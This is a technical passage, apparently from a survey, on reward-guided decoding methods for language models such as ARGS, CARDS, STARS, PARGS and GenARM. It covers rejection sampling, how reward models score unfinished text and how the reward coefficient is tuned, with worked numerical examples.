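Here r(x) is the reward model's score for the prompt alone, r\* is the reward target, t is the number of response tokens so far, including the candidate segment, and n is the maximum length. The setting α determines where the threshold starts between r(x) and r\*. It starts above r(x) because the first few segments influence the answer most.

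Suppose a prompt scores 4. With the paper's settings for LLaMA-7B (r\* = 8.5, α = 0.5, beta = 0.7 and 128 tokens), the threshold starts at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8.5 = 6.25. For a segment that ends at token 32, it has risen by a quarter of the remaining 2.25 points, to 6.81. Three possible segments would fare as follows:

| Reward | Reward minus threshold | Probability of keeping the segment |
|---|---|---|
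| 7.2 | +0.39 | 1 |
| 6.5 | −0.31 | 0.64 |
| 5.0 | −1.81 | 0.08 |

If the base model produced these three equally often, CARDS would need 1.75 candidates on average for each one it kept. With a threshold of 8.5 from the start, the probabilities would be 0.16, 0.06 and 0.007, and it would need about 14.

As a side effect, the schedule lets short answers finish without meeting the full target. If the base model ends its response at token 60, the threshold for the final segment is only 7.30.

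CARDS can't revise a segment once it has kept it, so keeping a low-reward segment early on can require extra computation later. Suppose CARDS keeps the segment with a reward of 5.0, and the next segment ends at token 48 and raises the total reward to 5.5. The threshold is now 7.09, so CARDS has only a 10% chance of keeping the new segment. The base model may have to resample that segment many times, even though the problem is in the previous one.

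A smaller beta makes the rule less likely to accept a segment below the threshold. As beta approaches zero, the rule becomes a strict test that rejects every such segment. Li and colleagues compared the two versions on LLaMA-7B. The strict test gave an average reward of 9.01 and used 1,090 base-model calls per response, while the probabilistic rule gave 8.71 with 744 calls. They recommend the probabilistic rule because it uses about a third fewer calls for a small loss of reward. Finding good values for beta and r\* requires a separate search.

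### Why a rule for whole responses can work on segments

To apply rejection sampling to a segment s, one needs to know how the reward-tilted distribution would choose the next segment. The answer is the total weight of all responses that begin with the prefix and s, divided by the total weight of all responses that begin with the prefix. Written out, that is

$$\pi^*(s \mid \text{prefix}) = \pi_{\text{base}}(s \mid \text{prefix})\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\mid \text{prefix}, s\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\mid \text{prefix}\big]}.$$

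Both averages run over the ways in which the base model might finish the response. The lower one is the same for every candidate segment, so it drops out of the comparison. Now define

$$V(\text{prefix}, s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\mid \text{prefix}, s\big],$$

and the target for a segment becomes

$$\pi^*(s \mid \text{prefix}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(s \mid \text{prefix})\,\exp\big(V(\text{prefix}, s)/\beta\big).$$

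This has the same form as the target for a full response, with V in place of the reward. V is a kind of value function that gives more weight to the better endings. If a prefix leads to a final reward of 0 or 2 with equal chance, its expected reward is 1, while V at beta = 0.7 is 1.55.

Nobody knows V exactly, so CARDS uses the reward model's score for the unfinished text. Li and colleagues argue that this score approximates V reasonably well when the segment ends at a natural break, but whether it is accurate enough is an empirical question. CARDS also departs from the target in a second way, which would remain even if the reward model scored every prefix perfectly.

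### A tilt that stops at the threshold

Exact rejection sampling compares each reward with r_max, the highest possible reward, while CARDS compares it with its threshold τ. When a reward exceeds τ, the exponential in the acceptance rule is greater than one, so CARDS caps the acceptance probability at one.

This shortcut is called quasi-rejection sampling. Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, proposed it for cases where nobody knows the true maximum or where no maximum exists. They also proved what it samples from. In the notation used here, the segments that CARDS keeps follow the distribution

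$$\pi_{\text{base}}(s \mid \text{prefix})\,\exp\big(\min(r,\tau)/\beta\big),$$

rescaled to sum to one. In other words, CARDS samples from a reward tilt in which every reward above τ counts as τ. At beta = 0.7, one more point of reward makes a segment about 4.2 times as likely to pass, provided its reward stays below the threshold. Above the threshold, an extra point makes no difference.

The effect can be large. Suppose there is a fourth candidate with a reward of 9.0 in addition to the earlier three, and the base model produces all four equally often. The table shows how often each would be the one kept.

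| Reward | Exact tilt | CARDS, threshold 6.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 90% | 37% |
| 7.2 | 7% | 37% |
| 6.5 | 3% | 24% |
| 5.0 | 0.3% | 3% |

CARDS treats the two best candidates alike, although the exact tilt gives much more weight to the first. Li and colleagues write that quasi-rejection sampling "maintains accurate sampling from the target distribution", but this is true only if the threshold is at or above nearly all the rewards that matter. Raising the threshold in CARDS changes the output distribution, whereas raising the constant in exact rejection sampling only slows the sampler down.

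Eikema and colleagues measure the error of quasi-rejection sampling by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of outcomes. They show that this distance is at most the share of the exact target that lies above the threshold. In the table, that share is 97% and the actual distance is 0.53. A higher constant reduces the error but lowers the acceptance rate. In one of their tests, the proposal and the target were so similar that the error fell below 0.0001 while the sampler still accepted a quarter of its candidates. They also estimate the error from the samples, so a user can see how much accuracy a faster setting loses. CARDS adopts the acceptance rule without these estimates.

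CARDS is faster than exact rejection sampling. If the highest possible reward for a segment were 12, exact rejection sampling would need about 260 draws from the four candidates to keep one, while CARDS needs about 1.5.

The ceiling may also limit over-optimisation. ARGS-greedy keeps favouring a higher reward, however high the reward already is. CARDS treats a segment that just clears the threshold the same as one that scores three points higher, so it optimises less strongly for reward above the threshold.

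The average reward of CARDS responses can differ from the target, r\*. For Mistral-7B, Li and colleagues set r\* at 9.0, and the responses averaged 12.49. The rule sets no upper limit on a segment's reward, and a good opening tends to lead to a good continuation. For LLaMA-7B, the average in the main test was 8.30, slightly below the target of 8.5. Li and colleagues describe the method as "guaranteed" to produce rewards above the chosen threshold, but that holds only for the strict version of the rule. The probabilistic version accepts some lower-scoring segments by design.

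### CARDS depends on the reward model's scale

CARDS compares each candidate's reward with a fixed number, so adding five points to every reward can make it accept every candidate. The same change has no effect on ARGS, which only compares candidates with each other.

In the worked example, adding five points to every reward score would raise the prompt's score from 4 to 9. With r\* still at 8.5, the threshold would fall from 8.75 at the start to 8.69 at token 32. The three candidates would score 12.2, 11.5 and 10.0, so all of them would pass. CARDS would keep everything the base model wrote, which is the same as ordinary sampling. If five points were subtracted instead, the threshold at token 32 would be 4.94 and the candidates would score 2.2, 1.5 and 0.0. CARDS would then discard about 105 segments for each one it kept.

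Moving r\* by the same five points solves this, so each new reward model needs its own target. When Li and colleagues used a smaller reward model, with 3 billion parameters, CARDS responses averaged 0.80 and ARGS responses 0.67, so a target of 8.5 would have been far out of reach. They still play down the problem, concluding that thresholds stay fairly consistent from one reward model to another because their two main reward models gave similar average scores on the HH-RLHF conversations.

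For the main experiments, Li and colleagues set the target just above ARGS's average reward to make sure CARDS would score higher on reward. Someone using a new reward model would also need some sample scores before choosing a target.

The reward model's zero point can also vary between prompts. Because training compares only responses to the same prompt, the model may score most answers to one question around 3 and most answers to another around 9. The r(x) term in the schedule compensates for part of this at the start of a response, but its influence fades as the threshold rises, and by the last token the threshold is r\* for every prompt. CARDS will then reject many segments in a row if the best available answer to a prompt scores 6, and will do hardly any steering if the worst answer scores 9.

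### Does the cut have to follow entropy?

The simplest alternative is to end a segment at every full stop. Li and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B with HH-RLHF prompts. GPT-4 and Claude 3 also rated the responses from 1 to 10.

| End of segment | Average reward | GPT-4 score | Claude 3 score | Base-model calls | Reward-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold | 12.17 | 7.66 | 8.12 | 568 | 29 |
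| Full stop | 13.44 | 7.80 | 8.19 | 880 | 39 |

Cutting at full stops did slightly better than cutting by entropy on all three measures of quality, but used 55% more base-model calls. CARDS therefore doesn't need entropy cuts to produce good answers, and the argument for them is efficiency. That argument is incomplete because the two versions weren't compared at the same number of calls. A slightly lower reward target might bring the full-stop version down to the entropy version's 568 calls, and the full-stop version has 1.27 points of reward to spare.

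Li and colleagues suggest that segmenting by entropy saves computation because it produces shorter segments, but their figures only partly support this. Dividing base-model calls by reward-model calls gives about 19 tokens per candidate with entropy and 22 with full stops. That difference accounts for roughly a third of the extra computation with full stops, and the rest comes from generating more candidates.

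A full stop also marks the end of a complete thought, so the experiment compared two ways of finding natural breaks and can't show whether natural breaks matter at all.

Graphics processors are most efficient when they generate several responses together as a batch, but entropy reaches the threshold at different points in different responses. Li and colleagues therefore averaged the entropy across the batch and cut every response at the same token position. With four responses in a batch, most cuts presumably fall where one or two of the responses are in mid-phrase. The average reward fell from 12.17 to 9.74, while the score from GPT-4 fell only from 7.66 to 7.48. Poorly placed cuts seem to have hurt the reward far more than the quality as judged by GPT-4.

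### Fixed-length segments: STARS

*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) modifies CARDS by using segments of a fixed length, called blocks, instead of searching for natural breaks. A 128-token response consists of four blocks of 32 tokens. The acceptance rule and rising threshold are the same as in CARDS, so the thresholds for the four blocks in the worked example would be 6.81, 7.38, 7.94 and 8.50.

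STARS also limits each block to 20 candidates, accepting the last one whatever its score. This limits a response to 4 × 20 × 32 = 2,560 generated tokens and prevents the endless rejections that a badly chosen target can cause, but it can let an unacceptable block through. Keeping the best of the 20 instead would avoid most of that harm without extra model calls.

Quamar and colleagues tested STARS and best-of-N on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with N at about 10 to match the computing budget. The tests used two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a third task of writing positive film reviews. GPT-4.1 compared each method's responses with unsteered ones from the same model. On HH-RLHF prompts, STARS won 73.3% of comparisons for Llama-3.1-8B and 72.5% for Mistral-7B, while best-of-N won 74.6% and 70.1%. Across all 18 combinations of model and task, STARS had the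 higher win rate in 10 and best-of-N in 8, and the gap never exceeded 3.2 points. With 300 prompts per test, each win rate is uncertain by about plus or minus five points, so the two methods are indistinguishable in these tests.

These win rates are a much better measure of safety than of usefulness. For the two sets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, GPT-4.1 was instructed to judge only how harmless the responses were. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked about picking locks to steal valuables. The STARS response falsely claimed that no known tool or technique opens a lock without leaving evidence. It also called lock-picking illegal in the United States, which is wrong as a general statement. It still counts as the safer response because the unsteered model began to explain how lock-picking works.

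STARS also improved only two of six models' win rates against Llama-405B, a much larger model. The headline result is for DeepSeek-7B, which rose from 49.3% without steering to 61.6% with STARS. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 50.7% to 41.6%, and a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.8% to 52.8%.

The 2025 experiments didn't include CARDS, so they don't show whether fixed blocks are better or worse than entropy cuts. Quamar and colleagues objected that entropy segmentation adds computation. Calculating the entropy adds very little, since the base model has already produced the probabilities. Entropy segmentation is inefficient mainly because it makes batching difficult. Fixed blocks solve that problem, because every response in a batch reaches its check at the same token.

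The revised version of *STARS*, for ICML 2026, makes the batching argument explicit and adds that a model can be confidently wrong. If the model states a falsehood with low entropy throughout, a method that waits for high entropy would be slow to check it. This objection only partly applies to CARDS, because its 32-token cap sends even the most confident passage to the reward model. STARS also checks after 32 tokens, so it wouldn't catch such an error any sooner.

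On HH-RLHF, the revised paper reports alignment quality competitive with the best methods that use variable segments. If that result holds more widely, most of the benefit of CARDS comes from sampling, scoring and resampling short pieces of text, and where exactly the cuts fall matters less. On newer models whose entropy rarely reaches the threshold, CARDS cuts almost every segment at its 32-token cap, so the two methods are nearly the same anyway.

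## Can a reward model judge unfinished text?

ARGS and CARDS both score unfinished answers with a reward model trained only on finished ones. These scores are useful only if they are close to V, the quantity needed at that point to sample from the reward-tilted distribution.

### The quantity an exact rule needs

The exact rule for a CARDS segment weights its base probability by exp(V/beta). The same rule holds for a single next token v:

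$$\pi^*(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid \text{prefix})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(\text{prefix},v)-V(\text{prefix})}{\beta}\right).$$

The soft value V of a prefix is beta times the logarithm of the average of exp(reward/beta) over the ways the base model might finish the response. Subtracting V(prefix) makes the token probabilities add up to one.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the base model has two ways to begin its answer about the wine-stained shirt, each with a probability of 0.5. "Use cold water" always leads to a decent answer with a reward of 2. "It depends" leads half the time to a vague answer worth 0, and half the time to a full guide for different fabrics worth 3. The reward model gives the bare openings 1.8 and −0.5. With these invented numbers and beta = 1, three possible scores lead to very different choices:

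| Score used | "Use cold water" | "It depends" | Chance of choosing "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the opening alone | 1.8 | −0.5 | 9% |
| Mean final reward | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Soft value | 2.0 | 2.36 | 59% |

The soft value gives the exact probability for each opening. Tilting the three finished responses directly gives the cold-water answer 41%, the vague answer 3% and the full guide 56%. The last two both open with "It depends", so that opening should appear 59% of the time.

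The raw reward fails here because it scores "It depends" as if the answer ended there. The mean final reward is the average score if the base model finishes the answer without steering. But the steering continues, and the soft value accounts for that. After "It depends", the reward-tilted distribution gives the full guide a probability of 95%. The average reward is then 2.86, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.50 gives a soft value of 2.36.

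The soft value falls towards the mean reward as beta grows, and rises towards the best reward any ending can reach, here 3, as beta approaches zero. At beta = 5, the soft value of "It depends" is 1.72, so "Use cold water" becomes the better opening.

Li and colleagues derive the exact rule for segments but then use the mean final reward as their value function. This substitution does no harm when final rewards vary equally across candidates. If the final rewards follow a bell curve, the soft value in the exact rule exceeds the mean by the variance divided by twice beta. CARDS sets beta to 0.7, so the difference is 0.71 points for a segment whose final rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and 1.61 points if the standard deviation is 1.5. Using the mean would undervalue the more variable segment by 0.9 points relative to the other.

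### What training leaves undetermined

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, argue that an ordinary reward model is not guaranteed to approximate either value. The Bradley-Terry loss involves only the scores of finished responses, so changing only the scores for unfinished texts, by any amount, would leave the loss the same. ARGS, however, relies on scores for unfinished texts to choose every token except the last.

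A reward model that minimises the loss on full responses may assign any number to any prefix. The proof of this theorem treats a response's reward as the sum of its tokens' rewards. If a three-token answer has a reward of 6, its tokens could contribute 2, 2 and 2, or 10, −9 and 5, or 0, 0 and 6. The prefix scores would be 2, 4 and 6 in the first case and 10, 1 and 6 in the second. The full response scores 6 in every case, so training on full responses does not favour any of these splits.

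In the extreme case, the whole reward comes at the last token. Every earlier prefix scores zero, so ARGS adds the same amount to every candidate and the choice depends only on the base model. The goal of the search is unchanged, because prefix scores cancel out of the total that ARGS-greedy is meant to maximise, but the reward gives no guidance for the first 127 tokens of a 128-token response.

The theorem is correct about what the loss permits, but it doesn't establish what trained reward models do. A reward model processes unfinished and finished texts with the same weights, so its scores for prefixes can't vary freely. Preference datasets also contain short answers, such as "Blot the stain with cold water.", that could be the start of longer ones. The ARGS results also rule out the extreme case, in which the reward is zero until the end. ARGS-greedy would then have produced the same text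 as greedy decoding up to the last token, but the two methods gave clearly different answers.

Rashid and colleagues tested a trained reward model on 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the others at 25%, 50% or 75% of their length. Two people picked the summary in each pair that looked more promising, and the researchers dropped the ties. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the full pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than chance.

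We would expect this pattern from the theorem, but each figure is based on at most ten pairs. A reward model that agreed with people 70% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of matching them on five or fewer pairs out of ten. The people were also guessing how each summary would continue, so some of the disagreement may come from their guesses.

### The evidence for and against prefix scores

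Li and colleagues accept that reward models can be inaccurate on arbitrary prefixes, but they argue that CARDS needs accurate scores only at the natural breaks where its segments end. To support this, they measured how often the reward model scores the start of the preferred response above the start of the rejected one on HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant conversations. With entropy-based cuts, this accuracy came close to the level for full responses. They also report a strong correlation on HH-RLHF between the reward of a prefix and the reward of the full response, which grew stronger as the prefix got longer.

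The accuracy result is more useful for steering because it comes from comparing two responses to the same prompt. Its ceiling is low, though, because it uses the ARGS reward model, which ranks only three-quarters of pairs of complete responses correctly.

The correlation is harder to interpret. HH-RLHF has only two responses per prompt, so the calculation seems to have pooled responses to many different prompts, and some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response. For example, two prefixes for one prompt might score 2 and 3, and their full responses 4 and 3. For another prompt, the prefixes might score 7 and 8, and the full responses 9 and 8. The correlation across all four pairs is 0.92, even though for each prompt the higher-scoring prefix leads to the lower-scoring response.

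A high correlation also wouldn't make the prefix score a good estimate of the mean final reward. Extending a prefix with the base model may raise or lower the mean final reward, but the average change is zero because the earlier mean already included every continuation. But the reward model's scores rise with prefix length, so the early ones must be too low. CARDS roughly corrects for this with a rising threshold.

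Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the CARDS claim in *TreeBoN* and reached the opposite conclusion. Their method generates many partial responses, discards the weaker ones and extends the rest, so it also depends on judging unfinished text. They used the same reward model and entropy threshold (3.0) as Li and colleagues, and compared the reward at one third of a response's length with the final reward. Cutting at a high-entropy point slightly improved the correlation between the two, but it remained very weak.

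| | Li and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | HH-RLHF, many prompts | Candidates for one prompt from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions |
| Length limit for generated text | 128 tokens | 192 tokens |
| Prefixes | Several lengths | One third of the response |
| Correlation with final reward | Strong | Barely any |

Qiu and colleagues emphasise that their responses were longer than those in the CARDS experiments. Length probably matters, because a 64-token prefix of a 192-token response leaves 128 tokens that can still change the reward. But their use of a single prompt may matter more, because it prevents differences between prompts from inflating the correlation. This makes their test closer to what a steering method has to do. However, one prompt may be unusual. If all its candidate responses had similar final rewards, that alone would make the correlation low.

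Their sentence-by-sentence scores, from a newer reward model based on Llama 3, show why stopping at a natural break may not be enough to get a reliable score. In a response explaining how to estimate a variance, the reward fell by 6.13 points at "you can use the following formula:" and recovered by 4.12 points when the response began to define the symbols. The low score would be right if the answer ended at the colon, but the sentence is normal in an answer that continues. If the response had been exactly at its threshold before that sentence, a CARDS check at the colon with beta = 0.7 would accept the sentence about once in 6,400 attempts.

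TreeBoN also provides a test of how much the scores matter in practice. Qiu and colleagues ran the same tree search with two different ways of scoring partial responses. One was an ordinary reward model. The other came from a model tuned with DPO, and it follows from the exact rule above. Rearranging that rule gives

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(v \mid \text{prefix})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid \text{prefix})} = V(\text{prefix},v)-V(\text{prefix}),$$

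so adding up these log-ratios over a prefix gives its soft value minus that of the prompt. A DPO-tuned model approximates π\*, which makes its log-ratios an estimate of the soft value. Qiu and colleagues used a version that gives earlier tokens more weight.

At a limit of 384 tokens, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN's tree search to best-of-128 in 62.2% of comparisons when DPO log-ratios guided the search, but in only 51.7% when the reward model did. The standard error is nearly three points, so the reward model's partial scores brought no clear benefit over scoring only finished responses. At 192 tokens the figures were 63.6% and 50.5%, but using DPO log-ratios only to choose among finished responses won 64.9%. The advantage at that length may come from DPO log-ratios scoring finished text better than the reward model does. At 384 tokens, choosing among finished responses that way won just 51.3%,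 so the partial DPO scores do seem to have helped. TreeBoN cuts at fixed lengths, however, so this experiment doesn't test the entropy-based cuts in CARDS.

These results support a limited version of the CARDS claim. Prefix scores carry some information on short assistant dialogues, especially late in a response, but there is little reason to trust them early in a long answer. This is a bigger problem for ARGS, which has to use scores at every token, including the first few. Xu and colleagues found that ARGS often produced gibberish as responses got longer. They blamed the scoring of partial text, although too high a reward coefficient could have the same effect.

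### Training the reward model on prefixes

The most direct repair is to include unfinished text in the training. Rashid and colleagues do this with a method called PARGS. They take an ordinary preference pair, cut both responses to their first i tokens, and keep the original label. The loss is the usual one, applied to the shortened pair:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w^{1:i})-r(x,y_l^{1:i})\big).$$

The method starts with an existing reward model and trains it for one more pass over a random sample of such prefixes. It then generates text like ARGS-stochastic, with 10 candidates per step. It doesn't need many prefixes. On the summarisation task, the average reward was 1.64 with as many prefix pairs as full pairs, 2.32 with one and a half times as many, and at most 2.36 with two or three times as many.

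The labels are noisy, since a preferred response may have a worse opening than the rejected one. Rashid and colleagues prove that this noise averages out with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, so that the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response beginning with one prefix beats a response beginning with the other. That probability depends on how the responses in the dataset continue each prefix, and the base model may continue them differently.

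Even when the continuations match, the learned score differs from the soft value. In the wine-stain example, a response that begins "It depends" would beat one that begins "Use cold water" 42.5% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. The trained reward model would therefore score "It depends" 0.30 points lower than "Use cold water", even though the soft value of "It depends" is 0.36 points higher.

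PARGS also doesn't sample from a single reward-tilted distribution. For each length i, define a distribution over prefixes of that length:

$$\pi_i(y^{1:i}|x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y^{1:i}|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y^{1:i})/\beta\big).$$

Rashid and colleagues prove that PARGS picks each token with probability proportional to a ratio of two of these distributions:

$$\pi(y_i \mid x, y^{1:i-1}) \propto \frac{\pi_i(y^{1:i}|x)}{\pi_{i-1}(y^{1:i-1}|x)}.$$

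The proof divides each candidate's weight by exp(r/beta) for the prefix they all share, which leaves their relative weights unchanged. The ratio π_i/π_{i−1} is generally not the exact next-token probability, because summing π_i over its last token doesn't give π_{i−1}, as it would if both belonged to the same distribution over full responses. The algebra holds for any reward model, so it also describes ARGS-stochastic at a sampling temperature of 1. Training the reward model on prefixes gives its scores a clear meaning but leaves the rule just as approximate.

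Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on 100 prompts per task, using a separate full-response reward model to score the results.

| Task and base model | ARGS | PARGS | Best-of-10 | p-value, PARGS against ARGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT2-large | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 | under 0.001 |
| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama-2-7B | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| UltraFeedback instructions, Zephyr-7B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 | 0.04 |

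The improvement is large for summaries, where GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS in 73% of comparisons. Some of this improvement comes from sampling, because ARGS was greedy in these tests, and a greedy version of PARGS scored 2.06. On HH-RLHF dialogue the gain could easily be chance, and GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 49% of comparisons, with 11% ties. Li and colleagues found ordinary prefix scores accurate on this dataset, so PARGS may have had less to correct. Best-of-10, which scores only finished text, did far better than PARGS on both dialogue and instructions.

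### Estimating how the response will end

A value function predicts the final reward from unfinished text. In controlled decoding, as Rashid and colleagues describe it, the base model writes many full responses, and an ordinary reward model scores them. A second network then learns to predict the final score from each prefix. During generation, its prediction replaces the reward model's score.

Predicting the mean minimises squared error, the usual training loss, so this method learns 1.5 for "It depends" rather than the soft value, 2.36. If the network were trained to predict exp(r/beta) instead, beta times the logarithm of its output would give the soft value, but a few high-reward responses would dominate the training.

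A value function also depends on the base model, because different models finish the same prefix differently. Developers who change the base model have to generate new responses and retrain the value function, so they lose some of the convenience of steering a frozen model. In experiments by Rashid and colleagues, controlled decoding scored below even ARGS, with an average reward of 0.32 for summaries and −1.08 for dialogue. The researchers ran this competing method themselves, but the results suggest that a value function has to be accurate before its theoretical advantage improves the output.

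Another option is to complete the response before scoring it. Transfer-Q, as Xu and colleagues describe it, takes 10 candidate tokens, generates a completion for each, and uses an ordinary reward model to pick the candidate with the best completed text. This way, the reward model scores the kind of text it was trained on. Averaging exp(r/beta) over several completions of each candidate, then taking beta times the logarithm, would estimate the soft value. A single completion gives a very noisy estimate. "It depends" would score either 0 or 3, so it would have an even chance of beating "Use cold water".

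Full completions also require a lot of computation. Completing 10 candidates at every position of a 128-token response takes about 81,000 extra tokens. When Xu and colleagues tested Transfer-Q, they reduced the computation by continuing each candidate for only 20 tokens. The reward model was still scoring unfinished text for most of the response, so the test is weak evidence of what full completions could achieve.

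### Rewards for individual tokens

GenARM, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced, changes the form of the reward model. Their autoregressive reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward of a response is its log-probability under that model:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Training uses the same preference pairs and almost the same loss as before. It raises the total for the preferred response relative to the total for the rejected one, with a constant that sets the scale. Because the total is a sum over tokens, each token has its own reward. At generation time, one pass through π_r gives the reward of every possible next token, and GenARM samples from

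$$\pi(v \mid \text{prefix}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid \text{prefix})\;\pi_r(v \mid \text{prefix})^{1/\beta}.$$

Xu and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to be a log-probability isn't restrictive. Any reward function can take this form after subtracting log Σ exp(r), summed over all responses to the prompt, which makes the probabilities of those responses add up to one. The subtracted term is the same for every response, so it affects neither the predicted preferences nor the reward-tilted distribution.

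The proof concerns whole responses, but GenARM normalises its probabilities at each token, which can change the result. In the wine-stain example, the matching π_r gives the three responses probabilities proportional to exp(2), exp(0) and exp(3), so its probability for "It depends" is 74%. The base model gives the openings equal probability, so at beta = 1 GenARM also chooses "It depends" 74% of the time, compared with the exact 59%. The results differ because π_r counts each possible ending once, whereas the exact rule weights each ending by its probability under the base model. GenARM can therefore give too high a probability to an opening with many possible endings.

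In practice, training doesn't determine π_r so precisely, because it uses a limited number of preference pairs, and many ways of dividing a response's total among its tokens fit those pairs equally well. Shen and colleagues criticise GenARM on this point, arguing that a model trained only on totals may spread the credit over neutral words such as "and" or "the", which weakens the signal from the few words that made people prefer the response. For example, if a 30-token answer scores three points more than the rejected one, each token could get 0.1 points of that lead, even if people preferred the answer only for its warning against hot water.

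The criticism is plausible, but Shen and colleagues don't measure how GenARM distributes its rewards. Xu and colleagues show one pair of answers about dealing with disagreement, in which their reward model gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel". One pair isn't enough to tell how often neutral words get credit. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) builds on the approach by training one autoregressive reward model to handle different mixtures of preferences, whereas GenARM needs a separate model for each preference.

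Shen and colleagues' alternative, LLMdoctor, measures each token's importance before training. It prompts the base model once to be helpful and once to leave out important information, then compares the log-probabilities of each token in a training response under the two prompts. If "cold" has a probability of 0.40 under the helpful prompt and 0.10 under the unhelpful one, its log-probabilities differ by 1.39. If "the" has probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, the difference is 0.04.

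LLMdoctor rescales these differences to lie between 0 and 1 and sets the small ones to zero. Tokens with nonzero values get a positive reward if they come from the preferred response and a negative reward if they come from the rejected one. LLMdoctor then trains a smaller model on these token rewards, with a loss that covers every stretch of text within a response. During generation, the smaller model's next-token probabilities steer the base model much as π_r does in GenARM.

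GenARM and LLMdoctor both beat ARGS and CARDS in tests by their own developers. An ablation gives some indirect support to the criticism of GenARM. When Shen and colleagues stopped setting small rewards to zero, LLMdoctor's score against DPO fell from 61.0% to 56.6% (a draw counts as half a win). But LLMdoctor doesn't fully solve credit assignment either, because the sign of each reward still depends on the label for the whole response. If a rejected answer contains a correct warning against hot water, the important words in that warning get negative rewards.

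## Why the reward coefficient must be tuned

Whichever reward model supplies the scores, ARGS needs a reward coefficient, w, to set how much they count against the base model's probabilities. If w is too small, ARGS writes what the base model would have written without it, and if w is too large, the text becomes incoherent. No formula gives the useful range in advance, so researchers find it by trial and error.

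### When the reward overrides the base model

Suppose the base model prefers token a to token b, but b has the higher reward. ARGS-greedy picks b when

$$\log \pi_{\text{base}}(b) + w\,r(b) > \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a) + w\,r(a).$$

Collecting the log-probabilities on one side and the rewards on the other gives

$$w > \frac{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(a) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(b)}{r(b) - r(a)}.$$

The coefficient has to exceed the log-probability gap divided by the reward gap. In the wine-stain example, where "first", "blot" and "dab" had rewards of 1.0, 2.2 and 2.4, this gives three crossing points:

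| Tokens compared | Log-probability gap | Reward gap | Second token wins when w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| first, blot | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| first, dab | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.86 |
| blot, dab | 1.4 | 0.2 | 7 |

The crossing at 1.86 doesn't affect the choice, because by then "blot" is ahead of both tokens. At this step, w = 1.5 and w = 6 produce the same word, but w = 0.9 and w = 1.1 produce different words. Every step has its own crossing points, and one changed word changes the context for every later step, so even a small change in w can lead to a different answer.

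The same inequality gives the reward lead that an unlikely token needs in order to win:

| How much less likely the token is | Lead needed at w = 0.4 | At w = 1.5 | At w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.8 | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 100 times | 11.5 | 3.1 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 times | 17.3 | 4.6 | 0.69 |

When one finished response scores 0.69 points higher than another, people would prefer it about two times in three. At w = 10, that modest preference outweighs odds of a thousand to one from the base model.

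### Rewards have no common scale

ARGS adds w · r to each log-probability, so multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would have the same effect as multiplying w by ten. In the example, the rewards would become 10, 22 and 24, and the values of w at which the winning token changes would fall from 1 and 7 to 0.1 and 0.7. At w = 1.5, the combined scores would be 14.6, 31.4 and 33.0, so ARGS would now select "dab", although the reward model still ranks the three tokens in the same order.

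The scale of a reward model's scores depends on its training data and on how long training lasts, even though the Bradley-Terry loss in principle fixes the scale by making a one-point lead mean a 73% chance of winning. Training on pairs with an obvious winner produces larger gaps than training on pairs that divide people, and too much training makes the model overconfident. The two main reward models that Li and colleagues used had similar average scores on HH-RLHF but different spreads, and the right w depends on the spread rather than the average.

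ARGS also compares the reward scores of unfinished texts that differ in one token, and training a reward model on finished responses doesn't determine how far apart those scores are. Two reward models could agree on every finished response and still need different coefficients. A value of w that works with one reward model is therefore a poor guide to the value another needs.

### From one odd word to incoherent text

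Suppose the response so far ends with "Then rinse it with cold". The base model gives "water" a probability of 0.97 and "air" a probability of 0.001, a log-probability gap of 6.9. If the reward model scores "cold air" two points higher, ARGS writes "air" whenever w is above 3.4.

Such errors matter more than their average size suggests, because ARGS picks the highest-scoring of k candidates, which favours those the reward model overrates. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of half a point. The most overrated candidate gains about 0.77 points on average. At w = 1.5, that gain offsets a threefold difference in the language model's probabilities, and at w = 10 it offsets about a 2,200-fold difference.

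The next step then starts from "Then rinse it with cold air". The base model's training data contains few texts like this, so the model is likely to spread its probability over more tokens, which shrinks the log-probability gaps that limit the reward's influence. The reward model is also scoring text unlike its training data, so its errors are likely to grow. Both changes make a second odd word easier to select than the first, and ARGS can't delete either word afterward.

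This process is more likely to start in a longer answer. If each token has a 0.2% chance of starting it, 23% of 128-token responses will go wrong, compared with 86% of 1,000-token responses. A coefficient that looks safe in tests with short answers can therefore fail on long ones.

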